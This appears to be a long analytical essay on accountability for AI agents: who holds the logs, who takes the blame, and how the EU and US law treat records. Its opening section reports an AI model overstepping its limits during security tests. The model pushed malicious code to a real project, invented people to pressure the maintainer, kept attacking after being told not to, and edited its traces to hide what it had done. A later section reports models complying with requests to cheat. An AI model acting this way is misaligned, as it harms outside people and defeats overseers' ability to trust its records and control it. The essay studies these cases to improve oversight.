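The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in the same month, in tests where it had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless.

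AISI discovered this because its security team's network monitoring, which kept records separate from the transcripts, flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The transcripts then showed what had happened. The evidence on the public website alone would have been less reliable, since the agent had already tampered with it.

AISI accepted part of the fault. It had given the models open internet access without live monitoring, had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs had set the task up wrongly, so that it appeared to have no legitimate solution. But AISI pointed out that models had also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

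*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined the model's share of the fault. The researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation with some of the information changed, which no court could do with a human suspect. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every sample. It usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

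These replays counter one defence of the model, that AISI's instructions had misled it. They don't excuse AISI, which could have prevented the harm whatever the model did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) makes the same point, stating that a test environment must keep models contained whether or not they behave as expected.

Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 package incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. For the AISI incident, a small group at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI arranged access for METR too. Irregular told Axios that it was running its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*,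 2026). The public still relies mostly on accounts from the organisations that ran the tests.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in simulations. Even with the transcripts shared, AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because of better training or because the newer models more often realise they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

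Neither organisation publicly blamed an individual. Anthropic said it was following the "blameless postmortem", in which engineers look for what went wrong without punishing anyone, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The blameless approach probably helped bring out the facts, but Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that somebody be able to impose consequences. METR can question Anthropic's staff and publish a critical report, but it can't fine anyone.

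### Were these people moral crumple zones?

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took much of the blame, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling such an emergency themselves.

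The term fits the subpostmasters, who took the blame for software they could not control. Their position was worse than that of Elish's pilots, who were blamed for a real accident. Many subpostmasters went to prison or lost their savings over shortfalls that existed only in the software.

McGee is a poor fit, because he could have braked and wasn't watching the road. Still, if the jury had accepted Tesla's view that he was solely at fault, he would have taken the blame for Autopilot's design as well as his own inattention. He avoided this partly because the victims' lawyers could afford an expert to look for data that Tesla said it did not have. The subpostmasters needed the same kind of help, but most of them got it after they had been convicted.

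There is not enough public evidence to decide the Kiro case. Amazon blamed a user, but it has not said who configured the permissions, whether that person could have foreseen what Kiro would do, or whether anyone faced consequences. Nobody became a human crumple zone in the security tests, perhaps because no employee had approved the models' actions one by one, so the transcripts did not name anyone who could easily be blamed. In an office where someone clicks "confirm" on every email, the log always includes such a name.

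### When a named person is a real safeguard

Organisations should still name a human owner for each automated system. The maintainer in the AISI incident had the power to reject code and did so. AISI's staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert, and Anthropic halted all its security tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. These people could stop the system, and they had enough information and time to see that they should. It would be fair to blame someone in that position who saw the warning signs and did nothing.

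Subpostmasters had no comparable power, since they could not correct Horizon's figures or run a branch without the system. The employee in the email case is somewhere in between, since he could have refused any single message but had no time to check them all. Amazon's new rule requiring peer review for production access will help if reviewers can say no without getting into trouble for slowing things down, but otherwise it will only add a second person to blame for the next outage.

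Agent logs could help distinguish the two kinds of owner, because they record refusals as well as approvals. An approver who has accepted a thousand requests without refusing one is probably not controlling anything, and an investigator should check for this before deciding how much to blame them. Even a real human safeguard can be weak, though. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

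In all these cases, whoever held the main record also had a stake in where the blame went:

| Case | Who held the record | What it showed | Who could inspect it | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fujitsu, with access for the Post Office | Shortfalls, many of them false | Subpostmasters hardly at all until the group action | Subpostmasters for two decades, then the Post Office; Fujitsu's share still open |
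| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla | Autopilot on in a restricted area, with no warning to take over | The plaintiffs, after their expert found traces in the car | Driver two-thirds, Tesla one-third plus punitive damages |
| Kiro outage | Amazon | Unpublished | Amazon's staff | An unnamed user, according to Amazon; the agent and those who let it act, according to reporters' sources |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Break-ins at real organisations, and reasoning that explained away the evidence | METR; the public for one transcript | First mainly the test setup, then the models as well |
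| AISI's tests | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions, most by one model | A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic, with access arranged for METR | AISI's test design and the models |

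## What does the law do with logs, missing logs and the claim that the AI acted alone?

An auditor who lacks a crucial record can report that a claim can't be settled, but a court still has to decide the case. It usually does so by applying the burden of proof, under which whoever has to prove a fact loses if they can't. In most lawsuits the injured person carries that burden, so a missing log tends to help the company that should have kept it.

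### "The chatbot did it"

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But a page the chatbot linked to correctly ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

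Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline never explained, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because it does not bind other courts and nobody defended the theory properly.

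Moffatt had kept a screenshot and so won without the company's log. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, no copy of the contract terms it relied on and no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference (he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline) and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars this defence by statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", though the plaintiff still has to prove everything else. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of defendants who had won with this argument,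 so the law is mostly preventive.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. To address this, the final text expressly allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people or companies were at fault.

These exceptions leave firms a lot of room to defend themselves. In the leaked document case, the firm could not argue that the agent alone caused the leak, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's choice of attachment. Matthias made a similar argument about the office elevator. The firm could also blame the vendor, which may persuade the public more than blaming the machine. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to the banned defence. Logs should matter more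 in such cases, because folder permissions, earlier errors and ignored warnings are the obvious evidence of what the firm could have foreseen.

Neither the ruling nor the statute requires anyone to identify a responsible person inside the company. Air Canada paid, and the decision doesn't name whoever put the chatbot on the website. Command responsibility requires a court to examine what a superior knew or should have known, but a claim against a company often doesn't. The engineering firm might therefore compensate its client while the sales executive keeps her bonus.

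### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits (Annex III), and some AI in products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). An agent that answers sales enquiries is probably not high-risk, so the firm in the email case might have no duty under the Act to log anything.

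According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its use. Article 12 lists what the logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for a face. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

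For other systems, Article 12 leaves the details open. Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim, such as a firm's claim that a person approves every email. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes that logs also record each transfer of authority, each time a person exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. These records would be very useful to investigators, but a company could reasonably reply that Article 12 mentions none of them.

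The Act also gives little protection against a company that edits its own log. Article 12 does not require a hash chain or a checkpoint held by an outsider. Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the company's own administrators are authorised insiders.

Article 19 of the amended AI Act requires a provider, roughly the vendor in this case, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The text is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and data protection law can shorten the period.

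Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. Suppose a job applicant learns after eight months that a hiring agent may have rejected her unfairly. She might find that the provider has a complete description of how the agent was meant to work, but nobody has a record of what it did with her application.

### Who can demand the log, and from when

National authorities can require a provider to give them access to logs under its control. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly, which include some built into very large online platforms. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office can enter a company's premises, ask its staff for oral explanations, order the company to retain documents, and impose fines. These powers come close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because officials can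 question people as well as read their files.

The logging duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
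- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I

Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore install a hiring agent in November 2027 and use it for years without the required logs, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Few agents are likely to stay the same for long, because vendors often replace the models inside them, but lawyers will probably argue about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

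### Overseers who can say no

The Act's rules on human oversight, which start on the same dates, could help the employee who clicked "confirm". Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

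If the sales agent were a high-risk system, the firm would struggle to show that an employee with dozens of prompts and a Friday deadline had that support. The log of his rapid clicks could then become evidence against the firm. Article 17 also requires providers to set out in writing the responsibilities of their management and staff, which resembles Thompson's advice to name overseers in advance. The article places no such duty on deployers, although the deployer's executive set the deadline in the email case.

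### A company that cannot produce its log

The EU's revised product liability law penalises a company that withholds its log, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

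Take an invented example. In January 2027 Marta buys a newly released AI agent to tidy up her home computer. She tells it to free up some space, and it deletes fifteen years of family photographs. The agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor has the only log. Marta has an empty folder, a work report that reads "Removed duplicate files", and a bill for €900 from a specialist who recovered half of the pictures. Her case might proceed as follows:

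1. Marta sues the vendor and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. Under Article 9, the court orders the vendor to disclose the log of that session. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect any trade secrets in the log.
3. The vendor has the log but fails to disclose it. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the agent was defective.
4. Marta still has to prove the damage and its cause. The court may presume the cause too, because lost files are a typical result of a defect in an agent that tidies files.
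5. The vendor may rebut the presumption, for example by showing that Marta told the agent to delete that folder. The best evidence of this would be the log.

Marta does not have to show why the vendor withheld the log. But the court can order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A vendor that deletes every log after 30 days might argue that it didn't fail to disclose the log because it no longer had it. If judges accept this, vendors could avoid the presumption of a defect by keeping logs only briefly. Even then, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and Marta shows that a defect is likely.

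She generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, and it would probably not apply to her agent.

The directive would not help anyone in the email case, because a leaked price document is not a kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with disclosure rules for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

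EU countries also have to put the directive into effect through national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so, and that countries were taking different approaches to disclosure. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. This could soon matter for agents that vendors released before December 2026 and continue to update.

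### Lost evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence, and its toughest penalties depend on intent. Suppose the engineering firm is American and its harness deletes logs after 30 days. The agent sends the price document on 3 March, and on 10 March the client's lawyer threatens to sue. The threat gives the firm a duty to preserve the log, but nobody switches off the automatic deletion, and the harness deletes the log on 2 April.

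A judge would first consider whether the firm took reasonable steps to preserve the log and whether other evidence could replace it. The mail gateway could supply a record of the attachment, but perhaps not of the employee's instruction to the agent. If the loss harmed the client's case, the judge could order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The judge could tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or rule against the firm, only if the firm intended to deprive the client of the evidence, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

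Judges can infer intent from how a company sets up its systems. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google knew it had to keep evidence for an antitrust case but let employees decide whether to save their chat messages, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. He concluded that Google had intended to keep the messages out of the litigation. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and they found against the company.

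There is a good argument for requiring intent. People often lose data by accident, and an accidental loss is not evidence that the data was damaging. Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, companies also complained that fear of sanctions made them keep far too much data. But the rule does not cover logs that a company deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, or details that its harness never recorded. A cautious executive can therefore choose an agent with a sparse log and a short retention period without breaching the duty to preserve, so no one will have to prove her intent.

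### Getting a log into evidence

If the log survives, anyone who wants to use it in federal court must show that it is what they say it is. The Federal Rules of Evidence set a low bar for this. A witness can describe how the system works and explain why it produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has also been able to certify the output of an electronic system in writing, or use a matching hash to certify that a copy is identical to the original. The other side can still dispute the log's accuracy.

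A matching hash doesn't show that the original log was complete or accurate, so opposing lawyers should ask for the mail gateway's records as well as the certificate.

The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, applies only to statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. By the same reasoning, a harness's automatic entry for a tool call should not be hearsay either. The employee's typed instruction is a person's statement, but the client could normally use it against the firm because the employee wrote it as part of his job.

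The agent's work report fits these rules badly. It may not count as hearsay because no person wrote it, yet it can contain false claims like a witness's statement, and nobody can usefully cross-examine the agent. In 2025 a US federal rules committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. A court that applied such tests to a work report would have to consider how often these reports are wrong. English courts, by contrast, still start by presuming that the computer was working properly.

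### Officials' agent logs as public records

When a government official gives an AI agent a task, journalists and voters may be able to obtain the log. The US Freedom of Information Act covers records in any format that a federal agency created or obtained and still controls, which in principle includes an agent's log. The Act does not cover Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and some internal deliberations, which could include a prompt asking an agent to compare policy options.

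Journalists have already obtained government officials' chatbot records. In 2025 New Scientist used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to get prompts that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT in his official role. The same year, reporters in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT conversations. An agent's log should be at least as open to such requests, and it would reveal more because it also records what the agent did.

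A government agency might prefer to keep only an AI agent's work report. American courts considered a similar idea in a case about the White House email system whose messages had exposed Poindexter and North. In January 1989, as Reagan left office, a group including the journalist Scott Armstrong sued to stop officials from erasing the system's backup tapes. The government argued that paper printouts would be enough. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected this argument for records covered by the Federal Records Act, because the printouts could leave out who had received a message and when. An agent's work report leaves out far more than those printouts did.

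A log on a vendor's servers may be harder to get. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the State Department had not improperly withheld transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, because he had moved them to the Library of Congress before anyone requested them. Congress has since extended the Freedom of Information Act to records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. It is debatable whether that covers a log that a vendor keeps mainly to run its own product, so agencies should settle the matter in their contracts before they buy an agent.

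### When the vendor holds the records

Companies have the same problem when they must explain a decision made with a vendor's system. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The phone company made the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how the assessment worked. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in the assessment. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, Dun & Bradstreet had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

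Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions that seriously affect them. But the Act does much less to ensure that the deployer can get the records it needs to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this requirement is meant to help providers meet their own obligations. A bank that buys a finished credit agent is a deployer, so the requirement doesn't cover its access to records.

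Deployers do get instructions. Article 13 requires these to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. This helps if the agent runs on the bank's computers. If it runs on the vendor's, the bank may have excellent instructions and no log. The bank would need to negotiate terms like these:

| Contract term | Why the deployer needs it |
|---|---|
| A list of required fields, such as recipients, attachments and approvals | A missing field can make the deployer's own policy undecidable |
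| Retention for at least as long as someone can sue | The AI Act's minimum is only six months |
| A complete, readable copy within days, with no charge per request | The Post Office's contract limited its requests for Horizon data |
| An immediate stop to deletion when the deployer reports a dispute | Routine deletion can destroy the log while lawyers are exchanging letters |
| Regular checkpoints sent to a third party | The vendor could otherwise rewrite the log unnoticed |
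| An engineer who will explain and certify the log | A court needs to know how the system produced it |
| The same duties for subcontractors, and after the contract ends | The model may run on another company's servers |

Reed Smith already advises companies to check whether their supplier contracts give them the information needed to defend a product liability claim. A large bank can probably insist on most of these terms, but a small engineering firm usually has to accept whatever the vendor offers. The Act lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms, but only for contracts between providers and their suppliers. It would be sensible to write a version for deployers too.

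Even under a good contract, the log goes to the bank, which is also an interested party and could decide not to mention the entries that show its own mistakes. An applicant who was refused a loan would still need a regulator or a court to make the bank hand those entries over.

### Should more companies have to keep logs?

Lawmakers could extend the logging duty to any agent that can send messages, move money or delete files for a business. The list of high-risk uses is based on the decisions AI helps to make, such as whom to hire, so it leaves out many agents that can do serious damage through ordinary office tools. Without a duty, the company that would benefit from a gap in the log also decides how much to record. Victims can't negotiate about this beforehand because most don't know the agent exists.

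Privacy is the best objection to keeping logs. An agent's log contains personal data about people who never chose to use the agent, including everyone who wrote to the inbox it reads. It also gives employers a minute-by-minute record of their staff. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and if the possibility of a lawsuit counted as a need, they could keep almost anything. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' choices. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

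Computing overhead is a weaker objection, because protected logging adds only milliseconds to each tool call. Companies spend more on the staff and lawyers who have to decide what to keep, answer requests and remove confidential material. When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they accepted that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. A wider duty would fall hardest on small firms, so it would probably need to be one that vendors could build into their products by default.

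Vendors also argue that logs can reveal trade secrets, such as the hidden instructions they give their agents. Existing laws reasonably address this by restricting who sees the log instead of excusing the vendor from producing it. Courts can limit access under the product liability directive, and authorities that obtain logs under the AI Act must keep them confidential. These protections may not satisfy a vendor whose direct competitor is suing it, but in that case a court could appoint an independent expert to read the log.

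A narrower duty would address much of the privacy objection. Companies could keep the few fields needed to check a policy like P-7 for several years and delete the full text of emails and prompts much sooner. But they would also delete the employee's typed instruction, which may be the only entry that leads investigators to the executive's order, so lawmakers would have to decide whether companies should keep instructions as long as records of actions.

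## How do leaders adapt when their instructions are recorded?

If companies had to keep the instructions people give to AI agents, managers would write theirs knowing they were recorded. Some would word them more carefully. Others would make them vaguer, move discussions to unrecorded channels, or have the logs deleted sooner. No published study seems to have examined whether executives change their behavior when they learn that an agent's log will record them. The closest evidence comes from studies of central bankers, government officials, volunteers in a dice game, and police officers.

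### Central bankers who discovered their own transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee is the group of Federal Reserve officials that sets US interest rates. Starting in the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Staff then erased the tapes, as members believed, but first they typed up almost every word and kept a copy. Most members learned about these transcripts only in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones after five years.

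Researchers can compare what the same people said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew anyone could. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, and the other members responded. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage studied these responses from 1989 to 1997. They found that members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy. Votes had always been public, and in their model the release of transcripts had no effect on votes, which supports their view that members were reacting to the transcripts.

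The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it:

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors, aloud | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents, aloud | 31 | 22 |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 |

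Dissenting votes fell too, although the Fed had published votes all along. Swank and colleagues found slightly more unexpected turns in policy in the second period than in the first, which suggests that decisions had not become easier. They think members had started to settle their differences before the meeting. The counts use data from Meade's *The FOMC* (2005). Meade later corrected some of her rates of spoken disagreement downwards but kept her conclusions.

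Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described these earlier conversations in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. Greenspan at first visited the governors privately before each committee meeting. Later he talked with them at their Monday meeting, the day before the committee met, where Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not attend the Monday meetings, which may be why their spoken dissent fell by only 29 percent while the governors' fell by 71 percent. From 1994 to 2013, governors cast just 4 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes.

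This is suggestive, but Meyer arrived more than two years after the change, so he could not compare practices before and after it. A chairman has good reason to count his votes in advance whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. Greenspan may also have become harder to contradict as his reputation grew.

### What the Fed gained

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts themselves. They looked separately at the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, and the discussion of what to do about interest rates, in which they respond to the chairman. For the average member, the changes after 1993 were:

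| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16% |
| Questions | −3% | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

The drops in statements and questions in the economic discussion could be due to chance. In the policy discussion, members clearly spoke at greater length, asked fewer questions and interrupted less. Editing may explain part of this change, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and could have removed short interjections.

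To avoid such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members still had a reputation to make, so publication should have affected them more. They prepared better for the economic discussion, citing more figures and raising a wider range of topics than veterans did. But they also became more timid in the policy discussion, where they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were more likely to go along with Greenspan.

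To estimate which effect was larger, the researchers checked whether colleagues later talked about the topics a member had raised. They found that newer members had become more influential, including on what Greenspan said at the next meeting, and they conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. That is a fair reading of the data, but the measure only tracks topics, and a committee can take up a newcomer's topic without setting a better interest rate. Private talks among the governors don't explain the whole change, since the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out.

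Both effects could easily appear in a firm that records its managers' instructions to agents. The sales executive might check which folders the agent can open before she writes an instruction that the board may read. She might also hold the real discussion the day before, as the governors did. The agent would still need a task, so the log would record her decision, but it would omit a colleague's warning that nobody could check that many attachments by Friday. Investigators would most need that warning to judge whether she understood the risk.

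### Messages set to disappear

Senior officials can now talk off the record on messaging apps that delete their messages. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser, set up a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. He accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. Goldberg watched the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, post the times of the strikes before they happened. Goldberg also saw that Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four.

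US law lets federal officials do business on a private messaging account only if they copy the messages to an official one within 20 days. A message set to vanish after a week is gone before that deadline unless somebody copies it first. A watchdog group sued, and a judge ordered the officials to preserve what they still had. The CIA then told the court that its director's phone showed the chat's name and settings but none of the substantive messages. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigated Hegseth's part, had to rely on the text in The Atlantic because Hegseth's phone no longer held the whole conversation.

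Nobody has shown that the officials chose Signal to avoid blame. The app is convenient, and disappearing messages are a sensible precaution against a stolen phone. But the effect on the record was the same whatever their motive, and the public has the conversation only because an outsider was included by mistake and kept his own record.

### Did freedom of information empty the files?

Freedom-of-information laws are one test of whether leaders respond to openness by writing less down. Many politicians believe the laws had this effect. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his memoirs because he thought officials could no longer be frank on paper.

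Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed British officials for a 2010 book on the UK's Freedom of Information Act and found few clear cases in which the Act had stopped people from keeping records. Officials needed the records to do their jobs, and some thought being caught without a record was riskier than having one. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act in 2012 could not conclude with certainty that it had made officials less candid in writing.

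Records that were never created are hard to detect, so this evidence can't rule out a modest effect. Swank and colleagues cite work by Alasdair Roberts (2006) on governments that adapted to such laws by changing how they kept records or by not creating them.

Two differences help reconcile the British and American findings. Fed members knew that the public would eventually read every word, while a British official could reasonably expect that nobody would ask for a particular memo. The Fed's transcripts were also a by-product that members could do without, whereas a department needs written records to function. Instructions to an agent are more like memos, because the agent does nothing without them. Leaders are therefore unlikely to stop giving recorded instructions altogether, but they can choose what to put in them.

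### Cheating by dial

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to say so explicitly. In the basic task, a dice game, each participant saw ten rolls on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one US cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

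In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules for which number to report for each possible roll. Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: an honest set, one with occasional cheating, or one with only sixes. Others set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

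| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, with chosen training examples | about 50% |
| Through a program, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, about 600 people could either report for themselves or delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

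To cheat by writing rules, participants had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", which is plainly a lie. With the dial, they could ask for profit without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the dial and the training examples would lead to more cheating because these methods offer more plausible deniability. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95 to 75 percent with explicit rules, which deniability can hardly explain.

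The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Only one of the seven positions on the dial counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. The results held up when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial and when they measured the size of the lies instead of counting liars. But participants could gain at most 25 cents, and none of them risked losing a job.

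The researchers' computers stored every dial setting, but participants still cheated, presumably because no one was going to question them about it. This suggests that logs alone may not keep managers honest.

### What happens when people type their instructions

Managers usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so a further experiment with written instructions is more relevant to the email case. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the dice game, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI model than from the human agent.

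The human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them extra for following their instructions. They also ran a second game about tax, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates at which agents carried out requests to cheat as much as possible:

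| Agent | Dice game | Tax game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, many of the people refused a request they were being paid to follow. That matters for accountability as well as honesty, because a subordinate who refuses can obstruct the leader and later act as a witness, and a leader whose agent complies doesn't have to deal with either.

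In the tax game, people also told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to declare, an average of 83 percent compared with 85 percent. The difference is small for one taxpayer but could add up across a country.

Leaders can get dishonest results without writing a dishonest instruction by choosing an agent that already behaves dishonestly. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose between agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A company that bought a sales agent because of its remarkable results might have no record of that choice except the invoice.

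### Why "maximise profit" is a good alibi

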